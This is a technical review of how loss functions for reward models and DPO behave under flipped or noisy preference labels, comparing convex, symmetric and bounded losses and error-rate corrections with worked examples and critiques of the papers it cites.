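A reward model that ignores length orders all four pairs correctly. Flipping the labels at a rate of 0.2 and minimising the logistic loss gives weights of 1.64 for accuracy and 2.60 for length. In the two pairs where the better text is shorter, the reward gap is then 0.05 × 1.64 − 0.05 × 2.60 = −0.05, so the model orders both wrongly.

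The reward model favours long texts because of the flipped labels on the first pair, even though these errors are purely random. The weight on accuracy would have to be about 28 to give the three close pairs their ideal gap of 1.39 through accuracy alone. The first pair would then also have a gap of about 28, and each flipped label on it would add a loss of about 28. The loss is lower if the weight on accuracy stays small and length separates the close pairs instead. Length helps one of them and hurts the other two, but the difference in length is five times as large in the pair that it helps.

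Long and Servedio also show that two standard precautions fail. Early stopping does not help, because they can rotate the dataset so that the algorithm reaches the bad solution in its first step. A fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights does not help either, because they can construct another dataset that defeats it. They also ran a larger test with 21 binary features, 4,000 examples and a flip rate of 0.1. Before the flips, a simple majority vote of the features classified every example correctly. With the flips, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and only slightly lower for the two algorithms whose losses have linear tails, at 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

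The theorem covers the exponential and logistic losses and the squared and cubic hinge. It excludes the ordinary hinge loss, which has a corner at a margin of 1, but that loss fails on the same kind of data. Van Rooyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 800 examples from a version of the four-point dataset, and those trained with the hinge loss had an average test error of 15% at a flip rate of 0.1 and 42% at 0.4. The theorem also excludes the squared loss, because it rises again beyond a margin of 1, and the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, because it falls below zero.

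### From two features to a large network

The theorem is a worst-case result for linear models, using a dataset tailored to the loss and the flip rate. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) argues that the restriction to linear models causes the failure, not the convex loss. Long and Servedio's own explanation is consistent with this. A linear model has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas an unrestricted model could classify every example with equally low confidence, so that every error has the same small loss.

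A large reward model lies between these cases. If developers train only its last layer, which is linear, the theorem applies directly. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that adding a constant term to the classifier would make the four-point example trivial, but this does not help a reward model, because any constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If developers train the whole network, it can learn new features and shrink the extreme pair's gap without affecting the close pairs.

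Even then, the model is not unrestricted in the sense that Mansour and colleagues require. A lookup table with a separate score for every text is still a linear model of pairs, since each margin is one entry minus another. When the logistic loss misranks texts A and B, the same conflict between pairs arises in a model with as many parameters as texts. This mechanism can therefore affect large networks, but nothing suggests that it typically reduces their accuracy to chance. In the digit experiment of Nishimori and colleagues, accuracy under the logistic loss declined gradually as the flip rate rose, and memorisation of a limited dataset could explain much of that decline.

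Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty on the squared size of the weights also makes the hinge loss and the smooth losses covered by the theorem robust to uniform flips. The penalty keeps all margins near zero, where each of these losses is nearly linear, so the shape of the tail doesn't matter. The drawback is that the classifier becomes very simple, assigning each example to the class whose average it resembles most.

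### The case for steeper tails

The argument so far supports flatter tails, but Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue for steeper ones because real models have limited capacity. They first show that, for all the standard losses, coming close to the lowest achievable loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose every model in the class gives almost equal scores to some pair of texts, such as two near-synonymous replies. A model that scores the two in the wrong order, or ties them, then has almost the same loss as the best model available.

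The abstract makes the stronger claim that a model can bring the loss to zero and still have an arbitrarily high ranking error. That is incorrect for the logistic loss, which is at least log 2, or 0.69, on every misranked pair, so a model with an average loss near zero can misrank very few pairs. The theorem is about models whose loss is near the lowest that their class can achieve, which may be far from zero. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the ordinary DPO loss leads to the correct order on a finite set of pairs if the labels are free of noise and contradictions, some model in the class ranks every pair correctly, and its scores can grow without limit.

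As a remedy, they subtract a required margin γ from z before applying the loss, so that a pair has a low loss only if the model separates the texts by more than γ. This does not help with the near-synonyms, because a model that cannot separate two texts at all cannot separate them by γ either. The new bound contains a term for unreachable margins that is close to 1 in this case, so it gives practically no guarantee. For the exponential loss, the shift has no effect, because exp(−(z − γ)) is exp(−z) times a constant.

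The argument about tails concerns a model whose score differences cannot exceed some limit K, trained with a required margin γ larger than K. Even a model that ranks every pair correctly then has some loss left over. Since every misranked pair costs at least ℓ(−γ), the share of misranked pairs is at most the average loss divided by ℓ(−γ). At best, this limit is

ℓ(K − γ) / ℓ(−γ)

which is [1 − K/(1 + γ)]ᵏ for a polynomial hinge and roughly 1 − K/γ for the logistic loss. A steeper tail makes the ratio smaller and the guarantee stronger.

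The derivation assumes that some model agrees with every label, which flipped labels make impossible. When they are included, a share ε of the labels has a reversed margin, and the model takes the gap up to K that minimizes the average loss. The table shows the resulting limits on the share of recorded labels that the best-fitting model contradicts, for K = 1 and γ = 3.

| Loss | No flips | Flip rate 0.2 | Flip rate 0.3 |
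|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (bounded) | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Logistic | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Squared hinge | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Cubic hinge | 42% | 73% | 88% |
| Polynomial hinge, k = 6 | 18% | 76% | 90% |

On clean labels, a steeper tail always gives a better guarantee. At a flip rate of 0.2, the cubic hinge's lead over the logistic loss shrinks from 28 percentage points to 9, and raising the power to 6 makes the guarantee worse. At 0.3, the squared hinge is the best of the five. Random guessing would contradict 50% of the labels, so none of the limits in the last two columns is useful. The ranking also depends on the required margin. With γ = 0 and a flip rate of 0.2, the limit is 40% for the ordinary hinge, 64% for the squared hinge and 71% for the cubic hinge, so the linear tail gives the best guarantee.

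The result therefore holds only in a weakened form under moderate label flips, and it leaves out the worst effect of a steep tail. The formula assumes that all pairs have the same gap, whereas Long and Servedio's construction relies on a conflict between one pair with an extreme gap and several with small gaps. Their theorem covers the squared and cubic hinge as well as the logistic loss.

Mohri and Zhong also describe a "fundamental limitation" of bounded losses, which is that the ratio tends to 1 as γ grows. They claim that the ratio falls to zero for the polynomial hinge, but their own formula for it, [1 − K/(1 + γ)]ᵏ, also tends to 1 when K is fixed, only more slowly. They acknowledge that bounded losses may be more robust to label noise.

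To test the theory, they trained models on HH with a required margin of 1. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with the squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. These can hardly be accuracies on unseen pairs, since HH's annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If they are accuracies on the training pairs, the cubic hinge made the model fit nearly every label, though perhaps a quarter of them are wrong, which suggests that losses with steep tails are risky for noisy data.

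The paper's headline figure is a 58.5% win rate against DPO for structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which makes the required margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two texts. SA-DPO keeps the logistic loss, so the win rate does not test the effect of tails. Mohri and Zhong trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods on a small preference dataset, and the ranking model PairRM judged the replies. Ranking accuracy on the most ambiguous UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 59% with DPO to 70%. Both results are evidence that adaptive margins can help.

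The explanation for SA-DPO's success is less convincing. SA-DPO is supposed to work by stopping the model from learning spurious differences between near-synonyms, but in a test on 100 such pairs the reported margin was larger with SA-DPO (6.3) than with DPO (1.7). Adaptive margins also don't protect against flipped labels. When two very different texts have equal scores, a required margin of 1 raises the size of the gradient on their score difference from 0.50 to 0.73, whether the label is right or wrong.

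### R3M and the capped logistic loss

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, take the opposite course and weaken the pull of contradicted labels. Their method, R3M, gives every label i its own offset δᵢ, which stands for the annotator's error or bias on that pair. The probability of the recorded label becomes σ(zᵢ + δᵢ). Training chooses the reward model and the offsets together, and a penalty keeps most offsets at zero:

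loss for label i = −log σ(zᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|, with λ between 0 and 1

A large offset can explain away a label that the reward model contradicts, at a cost of λ per unit.

For a given margin, the best offset has a closed form. Write c = log(1/λ − 1), which is the margin at which the logistic loss has a pull of exactly λ. If z is at least c, an offset would cost more than it saves, so δ = 0 and the ordinary logistic loss remains. If z is below c, the best offset is δ = c − z, which lifts the adjusted margin to exactly c. Since σ(c) = 1 − λ, substituting this offset gives

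loss = −log(1 − λ) + λ(c − z)

This is a straight line with slope −λ, and it joins the logistic curve at c without a corner. The formula no longer contains the offsets, so R3M is equivalent to a logistic loss in which no label's pull can exceed λ. A developer could implement it by replacing the pull σ(−z) with the smaller of σ(−z) and λ.

With λ = 0.5, c is 0, and every label the model contradicts has the same pull as a label on two texts with equal scores. With λ = 0.1, the pull is constant for all margins below 2.2. The gap for the isolated pair from the start of this section then shrinks by 26%, from 4.49 on clean labels to 3.31 after the flips, compared with 52% under the logistic loss. However, a reward difference no longer equals the log-odds of a preference.

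The capped loss is still convex with a linear tail, so its influence is bounded but does not return to zero. It also satisfies every condition of Long and Servedio's theorem, so for any fixed λ there is some linear problem on which it would do no better than chance. A small λ does protect against uniform flips as long as all margins stay between −c and c, because the loss is a straight line in that range and the flips only rescale the slope of the average loss.

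Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the rewards that R3M recovers. The bound is of the same order as for clean data if there are no more corrupted labels than rewards to estimate (one for each combination of prompt and reply). With more corrupted labels the bound is looser, but it still shrinks to zero if their number grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate meets neither condition as the dataset grows. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in the objective for the whole dataset, which averages the logistic terms over n labels but not the penalty. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for a single label, and at that value every offset is zero. The bound therefore applies to the ordinary logistic loss and cannot show that offsets improve on it.

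The case for R3M is based on its experiments. These used Llama-2 7B as the policy and Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. On HH dialogues, the DPO version of R3M had a win rate of 64.1% against the model before preference training, compared with 59.9% for standard DPO. On summaries, the win rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. Each win rate was measured on 800 prompts, which implies a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the gains are plausible but not large.

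R3M assigned a positive offset to 1.2% of the HH labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. Bukharin and colleagues interpret these offsets as detected outliers, and Claude 3 did agree less often with those labels. But an offset is positive exactly when the margin is below c, so the percentages depend on λ and the scale of the margins. They are not estimates of the error rate, and 1.2% is far below the estimates of that rate for HH.

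Experiments in simulated robot control, which are rarer, use a separate reward model and have known true rewards. R3M achieved a higher average return than the logistic loss in 26 of 27 combinations of task, noise type and noise level, although results varied widely between runs. The hardest noise type flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in reward, so an accurate reward model would assign these wrong labels the lowest probability. When this noise affected a quarter of the pairs, policies trained with R3M achieved 16% to 26% of the return achieved with the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for those trained with the logistic loss.

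## Bounded and non-convex losses

Bounded losses can reduce a wrong label's influence on training as the model disagrees with it more strongly, which convex losses cannot do. However, the main theorem supporting bounded losses relies instead on symmetry, which makes the effects of random label flips cancel out on average.

### Why random flips cancel

A loss is symmetric if its values at z and −z always add up to the same constant K. Take a pair on which the reward model has a margin of z when the label is correct. With a flip rate of ε, the margin is z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε, so the expected loss is

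(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε [K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK

The average over all pairs has the same form:

expected loss with flips = (1 − 2ε) × expected loss without flips + εK

When the flip rate ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, and the term εK is the same for every reward model. A model with a lower expected loss than another on clean labels therefore also has a lower expected loss on noisy labels. The same model minimizes both losses, and developers don't need to know ε to find it.

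This result holds for any class of models, including the linear models that Long and Servedio used in their argument against convex losses, whereas calibration gives a guarantee only for unrestricted models. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit the sufficient condition to Manwani and Sastry and also prove a converse, that only a symmetric loss ranks all models, including those with randomised scores, in the same order at every flip rate.

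The sigmoid and ramp losses are both symmetric with K = 1, so their values at margins m and −m always add up to 1. The sigmoid loss is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2, and the ramp loss is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.75 at −0.5. For the logistic loss, this sum grows from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 5.01 at margins of 5 and −5. Flipped labels therefore add more loss on pairs with large margins, and a model can lower its expected loss by shrinking those margins, even if it misranks other pairs as a result.

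The theorem concerns expected loss, so it doesn't show how many labels training needs. It also requires the same flip rate on every pair. If the rate varies, each pair's loss has its own factor 1 − 2ε, and pairs with fewer errors count for more. Bradley–Terry randomness has the same effect. A pair on which 60% of annotators prefer the better text has a factor of 0.2, compared with 0.96 for a pair on which 98% do. The unequal weights don't matter if some model can bring the loss close to its minimum on every pair at once. Otherwise, they can change which model is best. Nishimori and colleagues leave error rates that vary from pair to pair as a problem for future work.

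### Errors that depend on the order of the texts

Annotators may make more mistakes when the second text is better, for example because they tend to pick the text they read first. Nishimori and colleagues reduce such noise to a single flip rate by imagining a random swap of the texts in each pair, which leaves every margin unchanged.

Suppose the first text is better in 1,400 of 2,000 pairs, and annotators mislabel 70 of these (5%) and 240 of the other 600 (40%). After the random swaps, the first text is better in about 1,000 pairs, which include about 35 of the 70 errors and 120 of the 240. The same is true of the pairs in which the second text is better, so the error rate is now about 15.5% in both groups.

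The lemma then treats the data as if every label had a 15.5% chance of being wrong. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep this claim in the journal version of their paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. But the swaps only equalise the average error rates of the two groups. Each pair keeps its original error rate, which may depend on the content of its texts.

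The lemma excludes the earlier annotator who always picks GPT-4's text, but a milder bias causes a similar problem. Suppose GPT-4's text always comes first and is better in 60% of pairs. Annotators are always right when GPT-4's text is better and wrong 45% of the time when it is worse, so their average error rate is 18%. A reward model that always prefers GPT-4's text misranks 40% of pairs. A second model judges quality and misranks 20% of pairs, with the same error rate whichever text is better. If both models have large margins, each model's sigmoid loss is close to the share of labels it contradicts. The first model contradicts 22% of the recorded labels and the second 31%, so the worse model has the lower loss. With uniform flips at 18%, the shares would be 44% and 31%, and the better model would have the lower loss.

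The reduction to one flip rate is valid when the order of the texts carries no information about them, for instance because the annotation software shuffled them. It then covers annotators who favour the first position, but not those who favour a particular model or style.

### The unhinged loss

The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is the hinge loss without the cutoff at zero. Its values at z and −z add up to 2, so it is symmetric, and it is also convex because it is a straight line. It is the only loss with both properties, apart from changes of scale and added constants. If ℓ is convex and ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z), then −ℓ is also convex, so ℓ must be a straight line.

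The unhinged loss has a gradient of magnitude 1 at every margin, so it never gives a wrong label less weight. It is robust because wrong labels cancel some of the correct ones. In a linear model with a penalty on squared weights, each weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature between the text labelled better and the text labelled worse. Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies all these averages by 1 − 2ε in expectation, so their ratios stay the same.

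In the version of Long and Servedio's dataset with accuracy and length as features, the average differences are 0.29 for accuracy and 0.04 for length. Used as weights, they rank all four pairs correctly. At a flip rate of 0.2, the weights fall to 0.17 and 0.02, but the ranking stays the same. In van Rooyen and colleagues' test at a flip rate of 0.4, the error rate was 42% for the hinge loss, 22% for the t-logistic loss and zero for the unhinged loss. The t-logistic loss is neither convex nor symmetric, so giving up convexity is not enough to prevent errors from flipped labels.

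The unhinged loss has two drawbacks. It has no lower bound, so the model can keep reducing it by widening the gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly. Training therefore needs a penalty or a cap on the scores, and the cap then determines their size. The fitted model is also crude because it ignores how features vary together. On one of the standard datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% without label flips, compared with 5% for the hinge loss. At a flip rate of 0.2, the unhinged loss was still at 19%, while the hinge loss had risen to 21%.

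In a reward model with a separate score for each text and a penalty on squared scores, the unhinged loss makes each text's score proportional to its wins minus its defeats. Suppose texts A, B, C and D again have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, with equal numbers of comparisons between A and D, B and C, and C and D. Up to a common factor, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.76, which is the right order. If B and C are compared twice as often, B's score doubles to 1.52, which puts B above A. The best model under the unhinged loss is the same with and without flips, but it may be wrong in both cases.

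### A test on handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues also tested the hinge loss and three symmetric losses in their experiment with handwritten digits, where an image's true reward is its digit. They limited the network's scores to between −20 and 20 and trained it for 100 passes over the 10,000 pairs. The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 new pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No added flips | Flip rate 0.2 | Flip rate 0.4 |
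|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The labels in the first column are noisy because they are random draws from a Bradley–Terry model. For example, 27% of draws between a 3 and a 4 favour the 3. If all ten digits are equally common, about 8.6% of the labels favour the smaller digit before any are flipped. This noise may explain why the ramp and sigmoid losses perform best even in that column.

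The unhinged loss does badly because it is linear in every score, so each digit's score moves to one end of the permitted range, depending on whether the digit wins more comparisons than it loses. The digits 5 to 9 end up at 20 and the digits 0 to 4 at −20. The model then correctly ranks the 25 of 45 digit pairs that span the two groups and has to guess on the other 20, which gives an expected accuracy of 77.8%. The measured accuracy was 77.7%.

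The accuracy of the ramp and sigmoid losses also falls by more than 20 percentage points as the flip rate rises to 0.4, although the best model under these losses is the same at every flip rate. The drop is probably due to having too few labels, since 10,000 labels at a flip rate of 0.4 are worth only about 400 clean ones. At this flip rate, the symmetric losses are still 10 to 13 points more accurate than the logistic loss. Part of that lead probably reflects memorisation, since a model trained with the logistic loss for 100 passes over the data has time to fit individual label errors, and a shorter run might have narrowed the gap.

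### Gaps that no longer measure preference strength

If a share η of the labels on a pair favours text a, and t is the score of a minus the score of b, the average sigmoid loss is

η σ(−t) + (1 − η) σ(t) = η − (2η − 1) σ(t)

When η is above one half, this expected loss keeps falling as the gap t grows, so the ideal gap is infinite whether 51% or 99% of the labels favour a. Under the ramp loss, every gap of 1 or more is equally good. Minimising the logistic loss would give a gap of 0.04 at 51% and 4.6 at 99%.

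In practice, training stops at a finite gap, whose size depends on how long training lasts. Suppose gradient descent with small steps adjusts each gap separately, starting from zero. A 60% preference and a 99% preference have true gaps of 0.41 and 4.6, a ratio of 1 to 11. Under the sigmoid loss, by the time the stronger preference has reached a gap of 4.5, the weaker one is already at 2.7. After ten times as much training, the gaps are 6.9 and 5.2. The gaps stay in the right order, but their sizes are a poor measure of the strength of the preferences.

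Nishimori and colleagues accept this because, under their assumptions, the correct order is enough to guarantee a policy that improves on the reference model.

Symmetry causes this problem, not the bounded tail. The loss (1 − σ(z))², the squared error of the predicted probability, is bounded and redescending, with a pull of 2σ(z)σ(−z)², but its minimum is at σ(t) = η, the same gap that the logistic loss fits. Uniform flips therefore shrink this gap exactly as they do under the logistic loss, from 2.20 to 1.05 in the earlier example with a 90% preference and a flip rate of 0.2. Flips change η, so they change the fitted gap of any loss whose gap depends on η.

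### ROPO: a sigmoid loss with some logistic loss

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine the two kinds of loss:

loss = [4α / (1 + α)²] × [logistic loss + α × sigmoid loss]

The factor in front sets the largest possible pull to 1. With α = 14, the value used in most of the experiments, the pull peaks near a margin of −0.1 and falls to 0.58 at −2 and 0.27 at −5. It then levels off at 4α/(1 + α)², or about 0.25. The combined loss is non-convex, but its tail is linear, so it is not redescending.

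Liang and colleagues keep some of the logistic loss because the sigmoid loss alone pushes every predicted preference to 0% or 100%, which they suggest could lead to discrimination against minorities. They also expect the logistic loss's stronger pull on contradicted labels to help when the data is clean. The mixture gives finite but exaggerated reward gaps. For an isolated pair with α = 14, it fits a gap of 4.8 to a 90% preference and 2.0 to a 60% preference, whose true gap is 0.41. Label flips at a rate of 0.2 reduce the larger gap by 31%, to 3.3, compared with a 52% reduction under the logistic loss.

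The full method alternates between training and filtering. After a round of training, it drops a fixed share of the labels, usually the 20% with the highest loss. For each dropped prompt, it samples new replies from the policy, pairs them with the original replies, and labels the originals as better. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss is better than the logistic loss at telling flipped labels from correct ones. Their theorem for the logistic loss requires the model's predicted probabilities to be very close to the optimal ones, within 4 percentage points when the flip rate is 0.3 and the true preference probability is 60%. For the sigmoid loss, being within 50 points is enough. But the optimum under the sigmoid loss is a probability of 0 or 1, so being within 50 points of it only means ranking the pair correctly.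 If a model ranks two pairs correctly and one of them has a flipped label, the flipped label has the higher loss under both loss functions.

For any given model, the sigmoid and logistic losses rank the labels in the same order, because both decrease as the margin grows. The choice of loss can therefore affect filtering only by producing a different model, and it seems to have that effect. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries with artificially flipped labels, 60% of the labels with the highest loss were flips under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. A plausible explanation is that DPO had already fitted many of the flipped labels.

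### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues start from a different way of comparing the model with the data. Minimising the logistic loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the labels to the model's probabilities. KL divergence is sensitive to outliers because it contains the logarithm of the model's probability, which goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Hölder-DPO replaces it with a divergence from the Hölder family that uses powers of the probability instead. The version that they recommend, the density power divergence, leads to this loss for a single label:

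loss = −(1 + γ) σ(z)^γ + γ σ(z)^(1+γ)

The parameter γ is positive and controls how strongly the loss discounts improbable labels. By default it is 2.

In the influence function, the change multiplies DPO's weight on a flipped label, σ(−z), by σ(z)^γ. As the margin z goes to minus infinity, σ(−z) approaches 1 but σ(z)^γ approaches 0, so the label's influence vanishes. At z = −5 and γ = 2, σ(z)^γ is about 0.00004.

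The loss used in training differs slightly from the theory. The exact divergence includes an integral over all possible data, which Fujisawa and colleagues replace with an average over the training labels. They list this coarse approximation among the method's limitations. Differentiating the resulting loss gives

pull = γ (1 + γ) σ(z)^γ σ(−z)²

With the default γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is −3σ(z)² + 2σ(z)³, and its pull is 6σ(z)²σ(−z)², which is the same at z and −z. The loss is symmetric because its values at z and −z add up to −1. The cancellation theorem therefore applies, and the loss has the same drawback as the sigmoid loss, an infinite ideal gap for every majority preference. At other values of γ the loss isn't symmetric.

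#### The assumption about flipped labels

The theory of Hölder-DPO relies on a "tail contamination" assumption that, under the true rewards, the average of σ(z)^γ over the flipped labels is close to zero. This means the correct model must assign very low probability to almost all flipped labels. With γ = 2, σ(z)^γ is only 0.0003 for a flipped label on a pair with a true reward gap of 4, but it is 0.07 when the gap is 1 and 0.25 when the pair is evenly matched.

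The assumption fits errors on clear-cut pairs, such as clicking the wrong button on an easy comparison. It is doubtful for annotators who make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. Because the default loss is symmetric, it tolerates uniform flips even where the assumption fails, but the method still needs the assumption to estimate the error rate.

#### Estimating the error rate

If the flipped labels drop out of the objective, only the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − ε remains. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable factor ξ, which should settle at 1 − ε. They chose the density power divergence because ξ cancels out of the other robust divergence they considered.

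The best ξ has a closed form. Replacing the integral in it with an average over the training data gives the average of σ(z)^γ divided by the average of σ(z)^(1+γ). This ratio is never below 1, so it can never indicate any label errors. Multiplying the ratio by the average of σ(z) corrects this. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the result equals the share of correct labels.

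When conditions are less than ideal, the corrected formula measures how much the label probabilities vary. It can be rearranged to give the estimated error rate as the covariance of σ(z) and σ(z)^γ divided by the mean of σ(z)^(1+γ). Suppose the model gives half of the labels a probability of 0.95 and the other half, on more closely matched pairs, 0.55. With γ = 2, the estimated error rate is 12%, even if every label is correct. If a model has memorised all its labels, right and wrong, the estimate is close to zero.

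The estimated error rate also depends on γ. In the test on film reviews with 40% flipped labels, it was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. Choosing the γ that gives the right estimate would require already knowing the error rate. The method then marks the estimated share of the labels as mistakes, starting with the least probable. At γ = 2, 93% of the marked labels were real flips, but at γ = 6 only 83% were.

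### Which losses redescend

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no existing alignment method is redescending, and give proofs for five objectives: DPO, IPO, two variants of DPO that use an assumed error rate c (cDPO and rDPO), and Dr. DPO, the robust method of Wu and colleagues. In each proof, they analyze the pull on a flipped label as its margin goes to minus infinity. The table compares the pull on a contradicted label with the pull on a label at a margin of zero, calculated from each method's formula.

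| Method | Relative pull at z = −5 | Relative pull as z → −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| IPO (squared) | 6 | Grows without limit |
| cDPO, c = 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| DPO (logistic) | 2.0 | 2 |
| rDPO, c = 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.027 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0007 | 0 |

The result is correct for four of the five objectives, but not for Dr. DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues print the Dr. DPO objective as −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(z)^(1/β′). Its gradient multiplies each label's DPO gradient by σ(z)^(1/β′) and divides it by an average that is the same for all labels. This is the same vanishing factor as in Hölder-DPO, with 1/β′ in place of γ. With β′ = 1, the objective is −log(1 − average sigmoid loss), so on the full dataset it has the same minimiser as the sigmoid loss.

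The plain sigmoid loss is also redescending and already formed the larger part of ROPO's loss in 2024, so Hölder-DPO is not the first redescending objective for preference data. Its gradient does shrink faster, however. Once the margin falls below about −3, each further unit of decrease divides the gradient by roughly 7, compared with roughly 2.7 under the sigmoid loss.

The influence function also requires the clean-data loss to have a minimum at finite scores and to curve upwards around it. A symmetric loss has no such minimum if the model can widen every score gap without limit. For the sigmoid loss and the default Hölder-DPO, the influence function applies only if something restricts the scores, such as a penalty, a cap or conflicts between pairs.

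### What bounded losses cost in training

The cancellation theorem identifies the best model but doesn't ensure that training finds it. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025), which deals with classification in general, describes exact symmetry as too strict and says it makes losses hard to optimise. It instead proposes a graded measure, the variation ratio, which is 1 for a symmetric loss and higher for others.

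Bounded losses are hard to train with partly because they are nearly flat at very negative margins. If gradient descent with small steps adjusts a single margin, moving it from −5 to 0 takes about 26 times as long under the sigmoid loss as under the logistic loss, and moving it from −10 to 0 takes about 2,000 times as long. Under the ramp loss, a pair with a margin below −1 contributes no gradient, so only training on other pairs can bring its margin back above −1. DPO largely avoids this problem at first because every margin starts at zero.

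Even a start at zero can lead to the wrong place. Suppose a reward model multiplies one feature, accuracy, by a weight w. Two correct labels concern pairs that differ by 1 in accuracy, and one flipped label concerns a pair that differs by 10. The total sigmoid loss is

2σ(−w) + σ(10w)

As w grows, the loss approaches 1, its lowest possible value, and the model ranks all three pairs correctly. But at w = 0 the flipped label has five times as much effect on w as the two correct ones combined, because its texts differ so much. Training therefore makes w negative and stops at −0.29, where the loss is 1.20 and the model misranks every pair. Training that starts from w = 1 increases w instead. The logistic loss has only one minimum, also at a negative w. The sigmoid loss therefore has a better solution in this example, but training from w = 0 doesn't reach it.

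A common precaution is to train with a convex loss first. Luo and colleagues do this in RW-DPO, a non-convex method that starts from a finished DPO fit. It gives each label a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed) and lowers the weights of labels that the policy contradicts. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood in its objective unchanged, so each solution has a mirror image that distrusts the labels. Starting from the DPO fit puts training on the side that trusts them. This works if the fit points in roughly the right direction. In the linear model that Luo and colleagues analyse, it does when label flips are unrelated to the features and the features are symmetrically distributed, but errors tied to a feature can mislead it.

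Discounting labels that contradict the model also weakens correct labels on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Suppose longer replies are better in 90% of pairs, and the model has learned to favour length, with a margin of 4 on those pairs and −4 on the rest. The remaining 10% of labels are correct, and they are the only evidence against the shortcut. They supply 86% of the summed pull under the logistic loss, but only 10% under the sigmoid loss. These shares are the same as in the earlier example, where the 10% were mistakes, so the sigmoid loss reduces the influence of correct exceptions as much as that of errors.

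Experiments by Luo and colleagues indicate how often this confusion occurs. In simulations with flips only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO lowered the weights of 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and uniform flips, it lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the labels with lowered weights were flipped.

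## Correcting the loss with an estimate of the error rate

Developers can also keep the logistic loss and adjust it for the flip rate, the share of labels they believe are wrong. With the right flip rate, this correction can recover the size of a reward gap as well as its sign, which the sigmoid loss cannot do. The right rate is hard to find, especially when errors are more common on some pairs than on others.

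### Two corrections with opposite signs

The two simplest corrections combine the loss on the recorded label, ℓ(z), with the loss on the reversed label, ℓ(−z). For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so each combination equals the logistic loss plus a term linear in z.

Label smoothing treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and weights the two losses accordingly. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO):

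(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the loss on the reversed label and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing reduces each label's push toward a larger reward margin by ε, the estimated error rate, while robust DPO increases it by ε/(1 − 2ε). Both losses remain convex in the margin because they differ from the standard logistic loss only by a linear term.

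If a share η of the labels on a pair favours text a, the fitted gap t satisfies

- σ(t) = η − ε(2η − 1) under label smoothing
- σ(t) = (η − ε) / (1 − 2ε) under robust DPO

In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the share favoring the preferred response from 90% to 74%, so the logistic loss fitted a reward gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 shrinks the gap further, to 0.59, because it fits a preference of 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.48 = 64.4%. Robust DPO fits (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%, which restores the gap of 2.20.

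Robust DPO recovers the original gap because its loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random flips equals the logistic loss on the true label. This holds for every reward model, so the same model is best on both flipped and clean labels, whatever the model class. In the example with texts A, B, C and D, the correction recovers the true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0. It also solves Long and Servedio's four-pair problem, because a linear model can bring the clean logistic loss to zero there only by ordering every pair correctly.

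Label smoothing has the reverse effect, because its loss on a clean label equals the average logistic loss that random flips would produce. Smoothing clean labels with ε = 0.2 would therefore rank B above A, as real flips did.

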